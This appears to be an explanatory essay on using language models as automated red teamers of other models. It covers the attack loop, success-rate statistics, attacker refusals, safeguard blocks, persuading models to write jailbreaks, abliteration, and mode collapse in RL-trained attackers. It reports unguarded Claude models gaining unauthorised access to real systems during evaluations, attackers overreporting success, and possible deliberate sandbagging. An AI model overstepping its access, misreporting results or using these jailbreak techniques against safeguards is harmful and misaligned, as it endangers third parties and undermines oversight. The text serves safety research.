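# Limits of language models as automated red teamers of other language models

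## How one language model is used to attack another

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one as a chatbot or as an agent, which can also search the web, read files and run commands. Developers train these models to decline some requests and to obey some people over others, but this training does not always work. Red teaming means attacking such a system to find out where it fails. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

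The two types of failure that come up most often are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to withhold. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them, such as a web page that an agent reads during a task.

People first wrote these attacks by hand, and many still do. But writing them by hand is slow and expensive, and the number of possible inputs is enormous, so developers also use a second language model, which can write hundreds of thousands of attacks. This automated red teaming has found failures that human testers missed. When it finds none, the target may be sound, or the attacking model may have refused to write attacks, repeated similar ones, been too weak for the target, or had its attacks scored badly.

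### The attack loop

Automated red teaming has three roles. The attacker is the language model that writes the attacks, the target is the model or system under attack, and the judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge can be a program, another model or a person.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of training tasks from OpenAI. One is a harmless game in which the system message, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a conversation, contains a secret PIN and an order never to reveal it. The attacker controls only one lower-ranking message, such as the user's.

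The loop starts with a goal, here to make the target disclose the PIN. The attacker reads the goal and the target's instructions and writes a first message, perhaps one written as if from an administrator. A software tool adds the message to the conversation and sends it to the target. The judge, here a short Python program, checks the target's reply for the PIN. The tool then reports to the attacker whether the attack passed or failed, along with some diagnostics and sometimes the reply itself. If the attack failed, the attacker revises its message. It might drop the false identity and ask instead for text from which a reader could work out the PIN. The loop repeats until the attacker chooses to stop or reaches a fixed limit on calls, and the attacker then submits one final message.

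Guo and colleagues chose tasks like this one because a program can score them. They left ordinary jailbreaks out of the dataset because no short program can check whether a reply gives real help with a crime. That check requires a language model or a trained classifier, and both make mistakes.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) made choosing the attacker's goals a separate step in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge, and then trained an attacker to pursue whichever goal it was given. They did this because a target that refuses to explain one crime may still explain another. Separating the steps matters even more for prompt injection, because an injected instruction can be almost anything and no single judge covers every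 case.

### Prompted attackers, trained attackers and agents

The method predates the current generation of models. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes using Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to attack a chatbot that DeepMind had built on the same model. In the simplest version, Gopher did not revise its questions. The researchers gave it the first line of a list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list until they had half a million different questions. They put each question to the chatbot, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

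The researchers then tried three ways to make the attacker's questions draw offensive replies more often. One method pasted successful questions back into the prompt as examples. Another fine-tuned the attacker on them. The third used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's internal weights to make high-reward outputs more likely, and rewarded the attacker when a question drew an offensive reply. The most aggressive version of this third method drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker kept asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Later researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

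The same experiment shows that the failures found depend on the judge. Perez and colleagues also searched the replies to their original half-million questions for runs of 13 consecutive words copied from the training data, and found 1,709 cases. The offensive-language classifier had missed these because it was not designed to detect copied text.

Attackers today differ mainly in whether they have been trained to attack and whether they can act between attacks. A prompted attacker is an existing model that is instructed to attack, with its weights unchanged. A trained attacker has had its weights adjusted through training with a reward, as in the DeepMind experiment. Either kind can be an agent with tools, able to query the target while it works, keep files and write code to generate variants.

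*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared three ways of using a language model to attack another. It used prompt-injection scenarios from a public competition, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, prompted to write a single attack without querying the target, did about as well as the human competitors. It did better with a tool for trying attacks on the target. GPT-Red, an agent that OpenAI had trained to attack with such tools, did best.

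Part of the gain comes from making queries in sequence. In another test, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only model as the attacker, meaning one trained to follow instructions but not given the usual training to refuse harmful ones. They had it use the same number of queries either as independent attempts or one after another with the earlier results in view. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The PIN game shows why. GPT-Red learned to find a PIN by dividing the remaining possibilities into groups and using each answer to rule some out. Even simple halving narrows the 10,000 four-digit PINs to one in at most 14 truthful answers, whereas an attacker that forgets every answer still has thousands to guess among.

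### Meaningless strings, and what the attacker can see

Another family of automated attacks needs no language model as attacker. In the best-known version, a program appends a string of characters to a forbidden request, changes the string a little, and measures whether the target has become more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. It keeps the changes that help and repeats this hundreds of times. The final string is often gibberish. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, lists such optimisation separately from what it calls automated model-based red teaming.

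Unlike a language model, an optimisation program cannot refuse the task and has no habitual stories to fall back on. But Wallace and colleagues note that these methods often need access to the target's internals and a great many queries, and that the strings they produce transfer poorly to new models. Vassilev and colleagues are more positive about transfer, since some strings found on models with public weights have worked on closed commercial ones. Perez and colleagues wanted attacks in ordinary language because a question a user might really ask shows where the model goes wrong in practice. A string of symbols may make the model fail just as badly but leave its developers with little idea why.

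How far an attacker gets depends on its access to the target. With the least access, it gets only the target's replies. With more, it also gets scores, usually the probability the target assigned to each word it wrote. Two refusals can look identical even though the target came much closer to complying in one of them, and the attacker can use the scores to choose which message to build on. With full access, the attacker or the researcher running it can read the target's weights and calculate which changes to the input would shift the output. Security researchers call an attack black-box when the attacker has almost no information about the system's internals, white-box when it has complete information, and gray-box when it has something in between.

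GPT-Red had a limited number of queries. It sometimes saw the target's whole transcript after an attack, and it often saw the word probabilities. Outsiders attacking a commercial product usually get less access. Perez and colleagues counted access among the main advantages of an internal red team, along with freedom from the rate limits that companies impose on customers. A developer's attacker can therefore in principle find flaws that an equally skilled outsider would not, although outsiders have the advantage of needing only one attack to work.

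### Attack success rate

Researchers in this field nearly always report results as an attack success rate, but the term covers at least two quantities. The rate per attempt is the share of individual attacks that the judge counts as successful. The rate per goal is the share of goals for which at least one attack succeeded. The 3.7% in the DeepMind experiment is a rate per attempt, while Wallace and colleagues reported a rate per goal when they compared sequential with independent attempts.

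If every attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which rises quickly with *K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 chat model from Meta. One method scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first was given 392 attempts at each goal and the second was scored on one. Over 392 attempts, a method with only a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two scores do not show which method was better.

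They also ran a test that ought to worry anybody who has published a jailbreak. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study, left the wording alone, and sent each one 50 times to a small Llama 2 model with the randomness of its output turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. (Many of the requests were not very harmful, which is a separate problem.)

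The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that made random changes to the surface of a prompt was less successful than the other on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

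*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a goal as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. For a single goal, the probability of this is *p*^*k*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This rule measures how dependable an attack is. If attempts on a goal succeed 1% of the time, the goal is almost certain to be broken in 392 attempts under the lenient rule, which requires only one success, but has a one in ten thousand chance of being broken under the strict rule with two attempts. The lenient rule is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether a flaw exists, provided that the number of attempts is also reported.

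### Four conditions for finding a flaw

All of these rates describe attacks that somebody's attacker did make. To reason about the flaws it did not find, it helps to break a single attempt into parts. Suppose that the target has some particular flaw. One attempt will report it only if four things happen in turn, each with a probability that takes the earlier ones as given:

- *w*: the attacker tries, and does not refuse or hold back;
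- *c*: it picks a strategy that bears on this flaw;
- *e*: it carries the strategy out well enough for the target to fail;
- *j*: the judge recognises the failure.

The chance that one attempt reports the flaw is *w* × *c* × *e* × *j*. This does not include false alarms, where the judge reports a failure that did not happen.

In an invented example, the attacker tries in 90% of runs, hits on a relevant strategy in 2% of those, and executes it properly half the time. The judge catches 90% of real failures. The chance that a single run finds the flaw is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%. The chance of having missed the flaw is still 44% after 100 independent runs, but after 500 it is (1 − 0.0081)^500, or about 1.7%, which most testers would accept.

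Eliminating both the attacker's refusals and the judge's errors would raise the chance that an attempt finds the flaw from 0.0081 to only 0.01. Raising *c* from 0.02 to 0.2 instead would multiply the chance by ten, so 48 attempts would be about as likely to find the flaw as 500 are now. If any of the four factors is zero, as *c* is when the attacker never thinks of the relevant strategy, no number of attempts will find the flaw.

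The 1.7% figure assumes that *c* is 2% for the flaw in question, but in practice a tester knows at best an average over many flaws. Suppose *c* is 4% for half of a target's flaws and zero for the other half. The average is still 2%, but 500 attempts will find nearly every flaw in the first half and none in the second, so the search misses about 50% of all the flaws.

Feng and colleagues found a milder form of this in real data. They assume that attempts at any one goal are independent, but that the chance of success varies between goals according to a Beta distribution. The share of goals not yet achieved after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly as *N*^(−α), with α fitted to the results. If α is 0.4, a value they use in a simulation, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of its previous value. If every goal had the same chance of success, the share would shrink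 exponentially. Their method uses the results of 100 attempts to predict those of 1,000 with an average error below two percentage points, so the curve describes a given attacker's success rate well. But a Beta distribution gives every goal a chance above zero, so the fitted success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, even for an attacker that would never think of the strategy some goals require.

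## When the attacker model refuses to attack

Companies train their most capable language models to refuse requests to help break rules, and a request to attack another model can look like such a request. The models best equipped for red teaming may therefore be the most likely to refuse to do it. Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) noted in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a Scale AI study, that earlier researchers had relied on private uncensored models, or on less capable ones whose weights anyone can download, because strong models often refused.

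An unwilling attacker lowers *w*, the chance that an attempt is a real attempt. It can refuse, or it can agree and then write an attack too weak to test anything. Even a willing attacker can have its session ended by a safeguard classifier, a separate system that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Careless reporting counts all three cases as the target not failing.

### Refusals that count in the target's favour

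Nobody reads every message in an automated loop, so an attacker model's refusal can go unnoticed and be counted as a failed attack. If the attacker replies that it cannot help, the software may forward this reply to the target as though it were an attack. The target answers politely, and the judge records that it did nothing wrong.

A tester who notices the refusals can drop them from the total, but then the success rate covers only the goals the attacker attempted. Those are unlikely to be a representative sample, since models are most likely to refuse on the most dangerous subjects. Suppose an attacker is given 100 goals, refuses all ten that concern weapons, and breaks the target on 45 of the other 90. The tester can report a success rate of 45% with the refusals included or 50% without them, but neither figure measures how well the target resists attacks concerning weapons. A breakdown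 by subject would show no successes on weapons, the same result a perfectly robust target would produce.

Kritz and colleagues found that some models also agreed to act as attackers and then changed course, which the researchers called "regret". The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed but went back to refusing within a few turns, so the researchers could not use it. OpenAI's o3 also showed regret, but mostly after the target had responded to its attack, when it no longer mattered. Even a small chance of backing out at each turn adds up over a long conversation. An attacker that continues with probability 0.95 at each turn completes a six-turn attack 74% of the time (0.95^6), while one that continues with probability 0.7 completes it only 12% of the time.

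Sometimes the refusal depends on little more than phrasing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about a test in which Anthropic's Fable model received deliberately insecure code. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", after which some manual steps remained. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told the magazine that the model was working as intended. That may be right, but a tester who rules out a model as an attacker after it refuses one wording may be giving up too early.

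### Attacks that were never going to work

An attacker that agrees to help can still produce something useless. It may leave out the detail that makes a request harmful, so that the target gives a harmless answer and passes. An attacker may also refuse because it misunderstands the job. When Kritz and colleagues tried to recruit DeepSeek-R1 as an attacker, its written reasoning showed that it took the forbidden request as one it was supposed to answer itself, so it refused. A tester who saw only the refusal would have attributed it to safety training.

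The attacker may also need more tries than it gets. In the Scale AI study, no attacker produced a useful attack on GPT-4o in its first conversation, before it had seen how the target behaved. The best attacker eventually succeeded on 97.5% of the goals. A test that collected only one attack per goal from that model, with no feedback, would have made GPT-4o look almost unbreakable.

A model could also write weak attacks on purpose. This would be harder to detect than a refusal, because the transcript would look like an honest effort and the tester usually has no independent measure of how well the attacker could have done. Kritz and colleagues acknowledged a similar ambiguity when they had models attack copies of themselves, since a low success rate could mean either that the model was robust or that it was a poor attacker.

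One way to tell these apart is to aim the same attacker at a target with known flaws. If it fails there too, its failure against the new target doesn't show that the new target is robust. Another is to give the attacker strategies that have worked for somebody else. Kritz and colleagues first let each attacker choose its own approach and then, where it had failed, supplied eight strategies written by experienced human red teamers. Success rates rose, most noticeably against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more robust of their two main targets, so the attackers' own attempts had understated how vulnerable that model was. Some of the gain may have come from extra attempts, though, because each new strategy also allowed up to ten more conversations.

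### Blocked sessions

In November 2026 Anthropic described Anvil, a system in which instances of its Claude model search for ways past the company's own safeguards. Developers can switch off an attacker model's own safeguards for such work, but Anthropic also measured what happens when they stay on. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported that they blocked as many as 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request (*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026).

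Ordinary customers rarely meet these blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic classifier system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The two figures come from different tests and count different things, but the number of requests in a session does not explain the difference. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a block, the classifiers would stop only about 5% of 100-request sessions. Most of the blocks in the Anvil test also came at the start.

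Refusals probably occur because a red-teaming session is full of the material that safeguards exist to stop. When the team that maintains protections against biological weapons asks for a way around them, a classifier can't distinguish that request from a malicious one.

Safeguards that stop the attacker can make a search much more likely to miss a flaw. The hypothetical attacker in the previous section tried in 90% of its runs, and after 500 runs it had a 1.7% chance of having missed the flaw. If safeguards stop 97% of its sessions before they achieve anything, *w* falls to 0.03. The chance of missing the flaw after 500 runs is then 87%, and the tester would need about 15,000 runs to restore the original confidence. If the safeguards always block sessions on a particular subject, the attacker will not find flaws there however many runs the tester adds.

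A block rate of 97% is hard to overlook, but safeguards can also shape a test before it starts, leaving no blocked sessions in the records. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes an experiment inspired by Anvil but aimed at defence. Skye and Eam gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol the task of making a small open model safer after its refusals had been removed. They drew 675 test questions from two public collections, leaving out biological and medical material to avoid triggering safeguards. That was sensible for a small project, but it means the test cannot show whether the repaired model is safe on some of the subjects that matter most.

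### Attackers without refusals

A developer that owns the attacker can switch off the classifiers around it, but trained refusal remains because it comes from the model's weights. Large laboratories usually avoid this refusal by using a helpful-only model, like the one Wallace and colleagues used to compare sequential with independent attempts. Such a model can be as capable as the public version, but the developer has to guard it because it will help anyone who gains access with almost anything.

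Testers outside the laboratories can choose a model with lighter safety training, but it is often less capable. Kritz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that closed commercial models were still far ahead of open ones. An attacker's general ability affects its results. 智东西 reported that Anvil's attacks usually succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model.

Testers can also remove an open model's refusals. According to Kritz and colleagues, fine-tuning does this easily, so they saw little point in persuading open models to attack. Another method, abliteration, suppresses the internal pattern of activity that accompanies refusal. Skye and Eam did not have to do either, because they could download an abliterated version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that another user had published. Abliteration requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed commercial models. Some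 companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service, but the company decides what training it will accept. A red team needs only a model that will write attacks on other models, but a model modified by either method may also answer the forbidden requests directly. Training a model further to make it a better attacker also risks mode collapse, as happened with Gopher.

### Persuading a model to attack

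Kritz and colleagues took another route. They left the attacker's weights alone and talked it into helping.

One of the researchers, an experienced red teamer, persuaded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write jailbreaks by arguing that the work would help safety more than it would do harm. The red teamer avoided fictional framings and false pretences, partly because being open made it possible to give the model plain instructions afterwards without having to keep up a deception. Over a few more turns, the red teamer gave it general guidance on jailbreaking. The researchers then placed the whole conversation, unedited, at the start of sessions with 12 other models. Ten of them became working attackers. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept returning to refusals, and DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood.

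In each cycle, the attacker planned an approach, held a conversation of several turns with the target, received a verdict from a judge model and wrote down what to improve. It could still see its failed attempts during the next cycle. After at most ten cycles on one strategy, the researchers cleared the record and moved the attacker on to another. Attackers judged their own success at first but overreported it, so the researchers used GPT-4o as the judge during the attacks and had o3 recheck its positive verdicts with instructions that no attacker saw.

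The researchers tested the attackers on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 97.5% of them against GPT-4o, matching expert human red teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the persuaded models was o3, which succeeded on 60.5%, less than the best of the other attack methods in the comparison. These rates are per request, and they are generous because an attacker could have up to ten conversations with each of nine strategies before the researchers counted a request as a failure.

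The results show that a model that refuses to attack may still be very good at it, so a refusal is not evidence that it can't. Kritz and colleagues regarded their figures as a lower bound on what these models could do, because they had tailored the persuasion to only one of them.

It is less clear how much the method helps testers today. The results date from 2025, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. Persuasion also affects only the model's willingness to attack. A separate classifier still screens the session after the model agrees, and the Anvil figure suggests that few sessions would get past it.

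Persuading a model to act as an attacker is itself a jailbreak, and anyone can try it. A user who cannot get a model to answer a forbidden question can try to get it to attack a copy of itself instead. Kritz and colleagues measured this on 50 requests, mostly about weapons, hacking and other crimes. Over 12 months, the success rate of models against their own copies rose by 28% for Anthropic's models and by 66% for both Google's and OpenAI's. A responsible developer would want to close that route, but doing so would also take a capable attacker away from independent researchers who had no other way to get one.

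### Who can get a willing attacker

For a developer testing its own products, refusal is mostly a matter of access. The model already has the skill to attack, and the developer can turn off the safeguards that make it refuse. Anthropic did not have to make Claude more capable to get from a session that ends at the first request to one that runs for hours.

Outside testers need the developer's permission to use a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic gives some users access to models without classifier restrictions on their output. It gave broader access to red teamers at the US and UK government institutes that test its models, who received versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully guarded, as well as prototypes of undeployed safeguards. Anthropic found that deeper access let them discover more sophisticated vulnerabilities. These systems were targets for the testers to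 attack, and a tester who also wants a strong model as the attacker needs separate permission, possibly from a different company.

Other users face the default settings. Anthropic expected its safeguards for Fable 5 to block activities including penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. These are attacks on computer systems rather than on language models, but the difficulty is the same. Anthropic acknowledged that security professionals do such work every day and that it is designed to look like crime. The difference is context, or in Anthropic's words, "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The model cannot verify the person's identity or authorization. Anthropic therefore planned to keep blocking this work until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

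Professionals can get around refusals by using a helper model with weak safeguards or none. For one comparison with Anvil, Anthropic had outside experts try to get guarded models to carry out hacking tasks in a simulated environment. 智东西 reports that the experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaking 11. In nine of those cases, they had used such a helper to write or run attack code. Anthropic did not count these as successes because its definition requires the guarded model to carry out every step itself. There is a case for this rule, since code written by the helper reveals little about what the guarded model contributed. But a real criminal can use a helper too, so a test that forbids one measures the safeguards on a single model, not what an attacker with several models could do.

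Developers' poor record of controlling unguarded models weakens the case for giving more people access to attacker models that don't refuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a report by Anthropic about its own contractors. About 50,000 people had access to models without the biological-weapons filters. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat classification. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough to get access to the unfiltered models.

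Unguarded models can also do damage without a malicious user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design, again with its safeguards off, and took a series of unauthorised actions online. These were hacking tests, not attacks on other language models, but automated red teaming similarly needs a capable agent with tools, an instruction to break something and no safeguards. Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It has since changed its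 containment and monitoring and developed practices for outside evaluators.

Refusal is therefore an access problem, roughly as obtaining a dangerous pathogen is for a biologist. Someone can grant the access, and there are good reasons to be careful about doing so.

OpenAI took the most cautious position, with its trained attacker GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reported that the company considered it too dangerous to share. OpenAI can repair its own models before releasing them, but other companies would not have the same chance to repair their products first, and a tool that hijacks agents through web pages and emails would be immediately valuable to criminals.

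Because OpenAI withholds GPT-Red, developers of other products cannot use it to find flaws in their own systems, and independent researchers cannot find out which attacks it tends to miss. When OpenAI reports that a new model withstands GPT-Red, nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

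## Why attacker models repeat the same attacks

An attacker that never refuses can still use the same idea in most of its attempts. Gopher did this with its questions about being invisible, and attackers trained in 2026 repeat themselves in much the same way. This lowers *c*, the chance that an attempt uses a strategy relevant to a particular flaw. For some flaws, *c* can fall almost to zero while the overall success rate rises, so a tester who watches only the success rate will think the attacker is improving.

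### Four kinds of diversity

Attacks can differ in wording, meaning, strategy or goal, and each of these needs its own measure.

Researchers often use self-BLEU to measure how varied the wording of attacks is. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each attack against all the others and averages the results. Identical attacks score 1 and attacks with no words in common score 0, so a lower score means more varied wording.

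The usual measure of how much attacks differ in meaning is the mean pairwise cosine distance. An embedding model converts each attack into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two attacks is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The measure is the average of this distance over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in a set of *n* attacks.

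An attack's strategy is the trick it relies on, such as wrapping the request in a story or claiming official permission. To measure how varied the strategies are, a person or a program must first sort the attacks into families. The researcher can then report the share of attacks in the largest family, or the entropy of the shares, which is zero if every attack belongs to one family and highest if the families are equally common.

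Goal diversity is the range of things the attacker tries to make the target do. The simplest way to measure it is to count the different goals or categories of harm the attacks cover.

These measures can disagree badly. If an attacker translates one message into eight languages, self-BLEU will be close to zero, which normally indicates high diversity, even though all eight messages have the same meaning and use the same trick. If it inserts 200 different forbidden requests into one fixed template, the goals vary but almost nothing else does. If it tries eight unrelated tricks on a single goal, the cosine distance between its messages may be modest because they are all about the same subject. Calling an attacker "diverse" therefore means little without specifying what varies, such as the wording, the goals or the tricks.

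### A preference for typical answers

Even a prompted attacker tends to repeat itself, partly because of the preference training that helps turn a raw language model into a chatbot. In this training, people compare or rate answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people like.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people prefer familiar text, whatever its other merits. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model (one that has had no chatbot training) found it more predictable. The fitted weight on predictability, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias.

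The preference for typical answers matters most when many answers are equally good, because it then decides which one the model gives. Requests for a new jailbreak and requests for a poem both have many equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues used poems to measure the effect at successive stages of training in one family of models with 70 billion parameters. They scored diversity of meaning on a percentage scale, and the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training.

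Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity more than preference training did in that case, but researchers disagree about how general that is. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, and that some models' output is more varied than the data it is supposed to match. All of these sources report that preference training narrows the output.

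Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may not do much to vary the attacks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes tests in which models should have chosen evenly among several options but gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some tasks, the gap between the scores the model assigned to the options was over 14 on a natural-log scale, which makes the preferred option more than a million times as likely as the alternative. Doubling the temperature would halve a gap of 14 to 7, which still leaves the preferred option about 1,100 times as likely.

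Using attackers from several companies may not help much, because they may produce similar attacks. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users. They found in *Artificial Hivemind* that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that the team put 100 of the questions to 70 models, 50 times each, and that answers from different companies' models were often indistinguishable.

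None of these studies tested attacks on other models, so the size of the effect in red teaming is uncertain. Most of the missing variety also seems to be recoverable with a different prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers at once, each with its probability, they recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity.

### Reinforcement learning on success alone

Training an attacker with a reward for success adds a second cause, and a short calculation shows how it works.

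Let π(*y*) be the probability that the attacker produces attack *y*, π₀(*y*) the probability before training, and *r*(*y*) the average reward for that attack. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *r*(*y*) is just the attack's success rate. Training usually tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

Σ π(*y*)·*r*(*y*) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of π(*y*)·log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). It is zero if the attacker has not changed and grows as it changes more. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. The best possible attacker under this objective is

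π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange the formula to get *r*(*y*) = β·log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β·log *Z*, and substitute this into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving β·log *Z* − β·KL(π‖π\*). Training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum.

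The reward sits inside an exponential and β divides it, so with a small β a slight advantage in success rate becomes a huge advantage in probability. Take an invented attacker with three strategies:

| Strategy | Success rate | Share before training | Optimal share, β = 0.5 | Optimal share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| B | 50% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| C | 40% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

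B's success rate is 0.1 below A's, so with β = 0.05 its weight relative to A falls by a factor of e^(0.1/0.05) = e², about 7.4. C's success rate is 0.2 below A's, so its relative weight falls by a factor of e⁴, about 55. The weights are then 0.5 for A, 0.041 for B and 0.0037 for C, and dividing each by their total gives the shares in the last column.

This raises the attacker's average success rate only from 53% to 59%. C still works 40% of the time, but its share of attempts falls from one in five to about one in 150. If the target has a flaw that only C exposes, a batch of 100 attacks now has about an even chance of not including C at all.

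The formula also does not promote good strategies that start out rare. If two strategies succeed equally often, their exponential factors are equal, so training leaves the ratio between their frequencies unchanged. For example, a strategy that the original model used once in a thousand attempts will remain about a thousand times rarer than the model's most common strategy if both work equally well.

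The example treats success within a strategy as random. If success instead depended on the exact wording, and the attacker could learn which wordings work, then with a tiny β it would keep all its successful attacks in their original proportions and drop the rest. The attacks would stay varied, with strategy shares of 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this does not happen in practice. A real model cannot represent this perfectly filtered distribution, and as β shrinks, the optimiser moves towards solutions the model can represent, which put nearly all their probability on a few successful outputs.

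Some researchers treat the penalty as a safeguard against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps some probability on every option that had some to begin with. The proof is correct, but that probability can be too small to help a red team. With β at 0.005, strategy B in the example would keep a probability of about one in a billion. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to narrow comes from maximising the average reward. The penalty only opposes that pressure. GX-Chen (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, also attributes the narrowing to the objective rather than the algorithm that optimises it. If that is right, a better optimiser will reach the narrow solution sooner.

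Real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction in which training changes an attacker, but not how far. Published values of β are also hard to compare with the one in the example, because many algorithms rescale the reward first.

Several recent attackers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 attacks out of 16 succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training makes attacks like the successes more likely and attacks like the failures less likely. A success that repeats a familiar story scores the same as one that uses a new trick. If three of the four successes tell a story and the fourth uses a new trick,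 storytelling gets three times as much reinforcement as the new trick and will probably make up more of the next group.

### Thrillers and crime novels

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained attackers this way at Microsoft. Their method, AdvGRPO, also rewards an attacker for staying on the goal and following its assigned type of attack, and it can train a defender at the same time. It works well by the usual measure, attack success rate. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, went from breaking GPT-4.1 on 60% of HarmBench goals to 91% when allowed a conversation of several turns. Removing a model's refusals, known as abliteration, did not by itself make it a skilled attacker. An abliterated model with 8 billion parameters managed only about 14%.

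The researchers noticed that the trained attackers had become repetitive. They tested two published remedies on single-message attacks against GPT-4.1, training three copies of the attacker for 200 steps and having each write eight attacks per goal. Both remedies act on token-level entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) is.

Without a remedy for repetition, 83.9% of attacks succeeded, with a self-BLEU of 0.42 and a mean cosine distance of 0.30. Nearly all of them presented the request as research for a thriller or a crime novel. A bonus for unpredictable tokens made the attacks more diverse, lowering self-BLEU to 0.30 and raising mean cosine distance to 0.34, but it also reduced the success rate to 73.4%. Raising the bonus by 50% made the attacker incoherent. The other remedy, which rebalances the training updates to keep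 entropy steady, changed very little.

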